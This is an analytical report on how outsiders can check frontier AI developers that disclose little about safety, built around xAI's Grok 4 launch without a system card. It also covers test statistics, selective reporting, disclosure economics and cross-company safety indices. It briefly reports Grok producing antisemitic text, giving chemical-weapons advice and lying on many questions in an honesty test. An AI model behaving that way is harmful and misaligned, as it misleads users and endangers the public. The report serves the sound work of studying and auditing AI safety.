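# Outside checks on frontier AI developers that publish little about safety: whistleblowing, red-teaming and third-party audit

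## Developers that publish little, and the three outside checks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best current capability. Some laws define the frontier by the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it by performance and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Before a release, these companies commonly test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and most publish some of what they find. A few publish little, or say that they tested but leave out the details. Where the law does not force such a company to disclose more, there are three ways to check on it from outside. Insiders can report what they saw (whistleblowing), researchers can attack the company's models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming),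 and an independent body can inspect its claims and practices using non-public information (third-party audit).

### The case of Grok 4

xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded, released its model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. At the launch event Musk rated the model at PhD level "in everything", and a minute later above it, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Nobody on stage mentioned that Grok had spent part of the previous day producing antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler".

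xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (or model card), the report in which a developer describes a new model's tests, results and safeguards. For *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) asked the company whether a card existed or would appear, and got no answer. The closest substitute was a post on X by Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI. He wrote that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", meaning tests of whether a model can do seriously harmful things, but he gave no results.

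Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI could not tell whether xAI had done any safety training. Both critics worked for competitors, and Nolan pointed out that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their cards. Still, xAI had promised transparency about its risk assessments when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so it had more or less agreed to answer Marks's questions.

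xAI published some answers on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It had given Grok 4 thousands of plainly criminal requests in six languages, and the share that the model answered rounded to zero. On a test of practical virology, the model scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, compared with about 22% for human experts. xAI said biology concerned it most and that it had put filters on the relevant topics. Unnamed third parties had tested the model's hacking ability and found it weaker than a human professional's. xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear dangers, reasoning that states already guard the information and the materials. Its overall verdict was "low risk".

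In the card, xAI reported on the versions "now available to our customers" in August and gave no dates for the tests or the filters. Barak had complained in July that Grok was giving advice on chemical weapons. The filters may have been added later, or they may have been in place and failed to block that advice. Nobody outside the company can tell from the card, so it does little to confirm or refute what Hendrycks said about testing before the launch.

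xAI has published much more since then. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) appeared in September and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. On 30 December xAI (2025) updated its safety framework, the written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does about them, and stated that the new version complies with California's transparency law for frontier developers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) followed in April. The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and by October was changing its name again, to SpaceXSI, as Frank (2026), in *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI*, reported.

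The delay between a model's release and its model card also shrank. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day that model was released. Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) reported that when Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, the company announced record scores on two tests of how well a model blocks malicious requests, LatchBio for biology and HackerBench for hacking. HackerBench is the company's internal test.

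### What there is to publish

A published safety process has four parts, and xAI now has something for each. The first is a safety framework, which should state which results count as too dangerous. The December version of xAI's framework sets two such limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions on biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The second part is a system card, which applies the framework to one model. The third is the test results, with enough about the method to interpret them. The fourth is a set of governance rules that set out who decides and who is accountable for mistakes. xAI assigns "risk owners" and lets employees report breaches of the framework anonymously.

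Companies that disclose little can be in quite different positions. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can learn about it only from its products and whatever its staff let slip, and they have no promise to hold it to.

A company may also publish a policy but no results. xAI was in this position when Grok 4 came out, having published a draft framework in February 2025. Readers can judge whether a policy's limits make sense, but they cannot tell whether the company keeps to them.

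Or it may publish results that nobody outside can check, as in most of what xAI has released since August 2025. The Grok 4.6 card shows that even a report full of numbers can be hard to check. SpaceXAI wrote that the model scores below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. But the December framework contains no threshold for those knowledge tests, only a plan to add more limits, so a reader would need a later version to check the claim. The company gave outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards and reported in one sentence that they "corroborated" its own findings on hacking ability, but it did not name them. The dishonesty rate was 1.9%, against 43% for Grok 4 a year earlier, but the company had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. It is unclear how much of the fall comes from the model and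 how much from the grading.

None of this suggests that the figures are false. SpaceXAI also published some unfavorable ones. On StrongREJECT, a public set of attacks on a model's refusals, Grok 4.6 gave forbidden help in 3.9% of cases, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5. Five days after publication, SpaceXAI corrected several safety results and listed the corrections. Some of the results can also be checked. For a biosafety test by the outside firm LatchBio, SpaceXAI referred readers to LatchBio's site for the full methods and each model's score.

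### Kinds of access

How much an outsider can check depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, which any paying customer has, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. But Grok 4's customers never used the model on its own. xAI added a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and filters that rejected certain topics regardless of how the model would have answered. A refusal therefore reveals little about what the model could do if someone got past the filter. SpaceXAI switches its safeguards off when it measures dangerous abilities, because they would otherwise "mask the model's full capability".

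White-box access lets a tester inspect and modify a model, including its weights, the numbers that define it. The tester can then retrain the model to stop refusing requests and find out what information it contains, or study its internal activity while it answers. Any competent laboratory can get this access to an open-weight model without permission, because anyone can download the weights.

Even with access to a model's weights, an outsider cannot tell which tests the company ran, when it ran them, or who read the results and approved the release. Those facts are in documents and people's memories, and an outsider can learn them only through the company or someone who has worked there.

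### Whistleblowing, red-teaming and audit

A whistleblower is an insider, usually a present or former employee or a contractor, who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public. Whistleblowers get their access through their work, so they don't need the company's cooperation, and the company may well try to prevent the report. They can know things that outsiders don't, such as that a team never ran a test or that a manager overruled its result, though few employees see all of a company's safety work. Hendrycks's post, by contrast, was an adviser's defence of the company and included nothing that a reader could verify.

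Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. Developers use their own staff and hire outside firms to do it. Independent researchers, business customers and amateurs also do it, and they do not need the developer's help once a model is on sale, although the developer can close their accounts. Within days of Grok 4's release, people had noticed that the model searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Nolan reported that xAI confirmed this and changed the prompts. Microsoft, which offers the model to its cloud customers, ran its own evaluations. It warns buyers in its *Grok 4* that the model was "less aligned" than others in the same catalogue, with lower scores on safety tests and on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). A buyer who had read only xAI's card would hardly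 have expected this, although it does not strictly contradict the card's near-zero rates, since the tests differ and Microsoft was comparing models with one another.

A red team working without the developer's help can test only what the developer has released. It cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally, or find out what the developer knew at launch.

An audit can examine such matters. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification and evaluation based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation assesses the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor may need the model's internals, training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff, so the company must agree to the audit or be required by law to allow it. By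 this definition most outside assessments of AI today are not audits, because they rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. The anonymous evaluators of Grok 4.6 had more access, since they worked with the safeguards off. But the company summarized their findings itself, and an auditor's conclusions are useful to outsiders only if the auditor can state them independently.

Red-teaming could not confirm the claim Hendrycks made in July 2025, because a model behaves the same whether or not anybody tested it first. An employee who was present could confirm or deny it, and so could an auditor with the dated test logs.

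### Why developers keep quiet

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information. A card that explained in depth how a company trains and tests its models would help its rivals. xAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes to protect intellectual property, public safety and national security. It also guards its models' written reasoning, which a competitor could use to reproduce the models' abilities at a fraction of the cost.

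Some details are dangerous to publish. Describing a filter precisely helps people evade it, and listing the weapons questions that a model answers well would be worse. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers withhold their detailed scenarios for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks for this reason, and expect them to withhold more as criminals and states make more use of AI. As a middle course, xAI lists in its framework, in general terms, the steps towards a biological weapon at which its filters intervene, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies, but keeps its test questions private.

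Cost is another obstacle. Good tests take specialists and time, and a company in a race has little time. A less careful rival can skip the tests and make much the same claims. Brundage and colleagues argue that the responsible company therefore bears an expense whose value buyers cannot see.

National custom also affects how much developers publish. In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public file security assessments with the internet regulator before launch, and neither the companies nor the regulator usually publishes them. A developer there may feel that it has already answered to the authority that matters. Even so, Barak named the Chinese company DeepSeek among the developers that do issue cards.

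These are good reasons to withhold details, but much weaker reasons to withhold the names of the tests, the dates, or the identity of an outside evaluator. They can hardly explain xAI's silence in July 2025, since the company published much of the material six weeks later. Haste seems a likelier explanation. Confidentiality is also a reason to let someone trustworthy read the material in private. In its framework, xAI says it "may" give unredacted versions to vetted red teams and government agencies.

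A developer can publish a safety policy, comply with it and report its compliance accurately without much reducing the danger. In August 2025 xAI released its framework along with the first Grok 4 card, and AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the framework's honesty limit. A model passes if it lies on fewer than half of the MASK questions, and Grok 4 passed after lying on 43% of them. The critique added that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a capable model pursues aims its makers never intended. xAI kept the same limit in December. A company that publishes nothing may be testing with great care, but outsiders can't tell. AI Lab Watch could object to xAI's limit only because xAI had published it.

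## What it takes to believe a claim of internal testing

Developers often sum up their safety work in a sentence such as "we tested the model for this danger and found the risk acceptable". That sentence contains at least seven smaller claims, and it can still sound true when any of them is false.

| Smaller claim | Record that would support it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a test for this danger | Dated logs of the questions, answers and grades | Staff tried a few questions informally, or tested for a related but different danger |
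| It tested the model it released | An identifier for the tested version that matches the released one | It tested an earlier, weaker version |
| The testers tried hard to draw out the ability | The prompts, tools, number of attempts and hours spent | The model got one plain attempt at each question |
| The developer reported all the results | A list of tests made in advance, and a log of every run | It ran several tests and reported the best one |
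| It set the threshold beforehand | A dated copy of the threshold in an outsider's hands | It chose or loosened the threshold after seeing the score |
| The release decision followed from the result | Dated minutes showing who approved the release and what they had read | Managers had already fixed the launch date, and the results came too late to matter |
| The finding still holds | Test results for each later version | The developer has since changed the model, its tools or its filters |

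Testing normally produces most of these records, so a developer that did the work should have them. The developer could also edit or forge them, so it matters who else has seen them and when. Hendrycks's post about Grok 4 made only the first claim and came with no records.

### Which model, and how hard the testers tried

A developer that wants results by launch day may have to start testing before the model is finished, and early versions are often less capable than the final one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. A developer following the standard names the version it tested and, if that is not the released version, estimates how much the two differ.

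A credible report of internal testing also lists the safeguards that were on. McCaslin and colleagues would like developers to test with and without them, since retraining a model to stop refusing can also make it less capable. One OpenAI model did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards on than with them off.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The same model can score very differently depending on its prompts, its tools and how many attempts it gets. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which such techniques raised scores about as much as moving to a significantly larger model would. Someone else may get more out of a model than its developer did, so the developer's score is a lower bound on the model's ability, as argued in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI hacking.

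Testers can demonstrate their effort with a positive control, running the same procedure on a model they know has the ability. If the procedure misses the ability there, failing to find it in the new model is not evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how their tests performed on them.

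The format of the questions also affects what a test shows. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI used a virology test in a format where the model picks one answer from a list. o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, so o3 looked no more dangerous than o1. SecureBio, which built the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI didn't ignore any advice. But anyone who relied on the report would have missed the improvement.

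### Thresholds, decisions and updates

A developer can loosen a threshold and then truthfully report that its model is below the threshold. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments across versions of twelve developers' public safety frameworks. Where a developer had published an account of its revision, 30% of the significant changes were missing from the account. For another 34%, the account included only the general area, so readers had to find the change themselves. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

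Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up research and development, and it once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Zhu counted 44 significant changes in the latest one, from June 2026, and 24 of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Anyone who wants to know which limits applied to Grok 4.6 in August has to compare the texts line by line.

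Zhu does not infer motives. Language models did much of the coding and no second person repeated it, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but anyone can check the changes in wording against the published texts.

McCaslin and colleagues propose pre-registration, in which the developer tells the public or a credible outsider beforehand which results would change its conclusion. In their invented example, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, and a higher score means more testing is needed. Reed and colleagues examined three developers' reports, none of which specified what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had some for internal use.

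Even a threshold fixed in advance is no use if the developer releases the model without waiting for the test results. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and note that in some past releases it was hours or days. A longer interval makes it possible that the results affected the release decision, but doesn't prove it.

Results also go out of date, since developers update their models and users find ways to get more out of them. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to predict how much a model's performance will improve over three to six months, or over one to two years if anyone can download it. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), an economic model of ageing information, gives a reason to be wary of undated results. In the model, when it costs money to prove how old information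 is, people with fresh information pay to do so and people with stale information keep quiet. A developer can easily print the date of a test, so a missing date is a bad sign.

### What a clean result shows

If a model's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it refuses all *n* forbidden requests in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 straight refusals, the rate could still be 1%, or ten thousand dangerous answers per million forbidden requests.

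Kaur applied the rule to public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, and a model that refuses all of them could still have a true failure rate of 1 in 174. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the model would get a perfect score 59% of the time. To cut that chance below 5%, testers would need about 3,000 requests, and for a rate of 1 in 100,000 they would need about 300,000. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

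So a test that is big enough for one threshold can be far too small for another. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 on biology and chemistry questions is loose enough that 59 answers without a failure would support it. Kaur concludes that for very rare failures, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The rule also assumes that the requests are independent. In practice, test writers produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Under Kaur's rough correction, with 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 300 requests provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

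A clean test result covers only the kinds of request that were tested. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match attackers' requests.

Attackers can also keep trying, and a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over a hundred independent attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which covers AI agents that get several attempts at a task, warns that such statistical guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

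A skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed requests. If a red team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a new model cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to shift the odds as much, if dangerous models failed on 1 request in 1,000 and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. But if the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A developer's claim that its red team could not break a model is therefore hard to interpret without the team's record against other models. A hundred attempts by one expert also count as one trial if each builds on the last.

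A reader needs the exact numbers of failures and trials for any of these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from developers and found only one result reported with both. A failure rate that rounds to zero, as in xAI's Grok 4 card, could mean no failures or several.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its 2023 model Claude 2 responded to 4 of 328 requests with something worse than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each request and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, which is the figure users would want because they receive one response per request.

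### Choosing which results to report

A developer that chooses which results to publish can report a perfect score for a model that fails fairly often. A model that answers 5% of forbidden requests has a 7.7% chance of refusing every request in a test of 50 (0.95⁵⁰). If the developer runs ten such tests, the chance that the model refuses every request in at least one of them is about 55% (1 − 0.923¹⁰). The developer can then truthfully report that the model passed a 50-request test without a failure. If it pooled the ten tests, it would expect about 25 failures in 500 requests, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 140 billion.

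A reader who thinks the developer ran only one test will put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 6%, with 95% confidence. If the developer ran ten tests and reported only the best, the confidence in that limit falls to about 60%, and the limit has to rise to 10% to restore 95% confidence.

Companies have reported test results selectively to get a higher ranking. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, let a few preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they liked best. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real leaderboard, submitting several variants raised the best score even when the models were identical or nearly identical. McCaslin and colleagues raise the possibility that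 companies could report safety results selectively too.

Bias in internal testing need not be deliberate. Test software breaks and graders make mistakes, so teams have good reasons to repeat a test. But a team that looks for mistakes only when a result is alarming will end up with much the same bias as a team that deliberately seeks reassuring results.

A claim of internal testing is easier to believe if the developer listed the tests in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers fix the model version, settings and exact prompts before they start, and disclose any pilot tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting results, includes questions about unreported runs and about tests on versions other than the released one. It also suggests cryptographic hashes of private plans, which would let a developer show later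 that it didn't change them. None of these measures would reveal a run that the developer left off the list. To find one, an outsider would need the computing records or an employee willing to disclose it.

### What silence shows

It is natural to suspect bad results when a developer publishes nothing, and economists have worked out when this suspicion is justified. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) studied a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. Buyers who hear nothing assume average quality, so sellers with above-average products disclose their quality. That lowers the average among the silent sellers, which gives the best of them a reason to disclose too, and this process, called unraveling, continues until only the worst stay silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that the seller in these models can withhold information but cannot lie.

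In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager without it cannot prove having none. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect for a product test that is sometimes inconclusive.

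As a numerical example for AI, suppose the safety of models is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a quarter of developers are untested. The rest have been tested and can prove their result or stay silent. Outsiders value a silent developer at the average of the silent group, *x*, so a tested developer discloses its result only if it is above *x*. The silent group then contains the untested quarter, whose average is 1/2, and the tested developers below *x*, who make up 3*x*/4 of all developers and average *x*/2. Setting the average of the whole silent group equal to *x* gives 3*x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, so *x* is 1/3.

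In this example, half of all developers stay silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding a bad result. Outsiders value all the silent developers at 1/3, although those hiding a result average 1/6 and the untested average 1/2. More generally, if a share *q* of developers is untested, the cut-off is √*q*/(1 + √*q*). With only 1% untested, the cut-off falls to 1/11, and far fewer developers hide their results. So outsiders would benefit a good deal from knowing for certain which developers have tested, even without seeing any results.

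Real AI developers differ from the sellers of 1981 in several ways. Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has tested, as with xAI in July 2025. Developers also decide for themselves whether to test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender who privately chooses what to learn and, under certain conditions, reveals everything it has learned. A developer could likewise publish every result it has and still mislead people by avoiding the tests it expected to go badly.

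A bigger difference is probably that developers can rarely prove what they publish. A company with a dangerous model can write "low risk" as easily as a company with a safe one. If readers can't tell the two apart, a safe developer gains little by publishing, and unraveling never starts.

Disclosure also has costs, and in the standard models a fixed cost keeps every company below some level of quality silent. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) found that full disclosure is sometimes possible despite costs, especially if extreme outcomes are fairly likely, but that companies often disclose less when outsiders are unsure of the companies' disclosure costs. AI developers benefit from that uncertainty, because outsiders can't easily judge whether a given detail about biology is too dangerous to publish.

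Finally, the audience has to be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a disclosure game in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* Senders revealed good results and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who choose a chatbot get hardly any feedback about its catastrophic risks, and most victims of a disaster would never have bought the product. A developer may therefore lose few customers by keeping quiet, whatever its results, so its silence is much weaker evidence of danger than the 1981 models suggest.

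### Reporting standards

STREAM, the standard McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, is a 28-item checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The items cover the danger being tested for, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the scores, a comparison such as human experts' results, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each item. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report.

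Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time. Of the checklist's 23 items, 16 appeared at least in part in one or more of the reports, and seven appeared in none. No report included a sample question or a full description of the elicitation.

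Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but gave readers no way to interpret the scores. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A badly designed test can get a full score if the report describes it well enough for readers to notice the flaws. A test that never took place can too, because nobody checks the entries except those an independent body has confirmed.

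### Safety cases

Even a complete report leaves readers to work out what the results imply. In a safety case, the developer has to state a conclusion and argue for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the usual definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases come from safety-critical engineering and have spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

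*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for arguing that a model cannot give hackers dangerous help. It starts from the ways a hacker could do serious harm with the model and derives smaller tasks that stand in for the real attacks. If the danger is that a beginner breaks into a company's network, one such task might be to find a flaw in a practice server. The template then defines the conditions for testing the model on these tasks and connects the results to the overall conclusion.

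When the steps are laid out like this, a critic can challenge a particular one. For example, the practice server may have been harder to break into than a real one, or the model may have lacked a tool that any hacker would have. A critic can't raise these objections when a developer only announces that the risk is low. How well outsiders can confirm the evidence still depends on their access, which Brundage and colleagues grade in four AI Assurance Levels.

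A developer can argue that a model is not capable enough to do harm only while that is true. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. After Grok 4's virology score, xAI could hardly have argued that the model lacked the knowledge, so it had to rely on its filters. Test results for filters go out of date whenever somebody finds a new way around them.

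## What public documents show about each developer

Several groups of researchers have compared developers using the documents they publish. The most recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the large-scale risks of AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Most of the evidence was public, but they also sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. xAI had answered the previous survey but did not answer this one.

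### Who publishes what

The Institute examined one leading model from each company. Its evidence sheets give this picture as of early June:

| Developer | Safety framework | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Outside testers before release | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Published | One named | Published |
| OpenAI | Published | Published | Five named | Published |
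| Google DeepMind | Published | Published | Three named | Some rules in Google's code of conduct |
| Meta | Published | Published | Eight named | Partly published |
| xAI | Published | Published, with gaps | Not specified | Not published |
| Z.ai | None | No details | None, by its own account | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | None found | None found | Mentioned in its code of ethics |
| DeepSeek | None | None found | None found | None found |
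| Mistral | None | None found | None found | Not published, though it says it has one |

Z.ai and the French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies agreed to publish a safety framework, but two years later neither had published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the commitments.

The Institute found no details of the internal safety tests that Z.ai says it ran on its GLM-5 model, though it recorded that Z.ai had released the same version that went through the final tests. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds flaws in real software. It presented the score as evidence of the model's skill and didn't discuss the risk.

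Some companies that the index doesn't cover also have frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks. These are the five in the table plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. METR counted twenty companies that had made the Seoul pledge by then.

Some developers appear in none of these comparisons, including the American start-up Safe Superintelligence and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The Institute uses a public leaderboard to select mainly companies that have released highly capable models. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it private could therefore stay out of the index.

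### What the frameworks contain

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to trying to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

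Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine elements. xAI had six and lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to elicitation and a schedule for testing.

A safety framework can include thresholds without committing the company to much. METR found that xAI's framework has thresholds, and noted that xAI relies on numerical test scores more than most developers do. But the framework describes procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that it gives nobody clear authority to act on a result, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

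The reviewers also found that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of its executives. Most developers describe their thresholds without giving numbers, which leaves them a lot of room to decide whether a model has crossed one.

METR has some stake in the subject, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and works with several of the companies. But its comparison gives no grades and quotes the policies at length, so readers can easily check its classifications.

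### Outside testers and whistleblowing policies

According to the Institute's sheets, the four companies that named their outside testers used them differently. OpenAI gave some testers a version of GPT-5.5 that doesn't refuse requests, and allowed up to three weeks of continuous access. It put the model into broad internal use before the testing finished, whereas Meta completed its outside tests before taking that step. Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters for testers and wrote its own summaries of their findings. OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include, and testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing.

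These documents therefore show who tested each model and roughly what they looked at, but most of the results appear in a form the company approved. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its own safety tests for the model and its interpretation of the results.

That finding depends partly on which models the Institute chose. For Anthropic, it chose Claude Opus 4.7. METR had published an outside review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Anthropic had also run trials to measure how much Opus 4.6 helped human participants with biology, but it did not repeat them for Opus 4.7.

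A company's whistleblowing policy affects whether employees will report a skipped test. The Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether nondisclosure agreements make an exception for safety concerns. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. No company showed that it watches for retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

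Google did nearly as well as Anthropic without publishing a full policy, because it described its rules in the survey. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it got almost no points because the Institute gives zero wherever it has no information. Its employees may still be protected. Meta's score doesn't show that its employees are safe, since the reviewers noted that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

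### From documents to scores

The Institute gave its evidence to seven outside reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided how to weight the indicators. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

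Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a more mechanical method. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including red-teaming their models and protecting the weights from theft. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 decisions. All the researchers then discussed the disagreements.

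The average score was a little over half. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risks named in the commitments. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that area as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%, so 17% must be the right figure.

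*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of the studies and covers transparency in general. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, 34 of which concern inputs such as training data, computing power and energy. Ten concern a model's risks and built-in safeguards, and another twelve concern safeguards added downstream and monitoring after release. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

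The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had replaced many of the indicators and added companies that publish little. But all six companies for which they report a change since 2024 lost points, with Meta losing 29 and Mistral 37. Some clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, had disclosed the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model, but did not do so in 2025.

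| Developer | AI Safety Index, 2026 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 80% | Middle group (average 36) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 83% | Middle group |
| Google | C (2.01) | 77% | Middle group |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 67% | Middle group |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Did not sign | Not scored |
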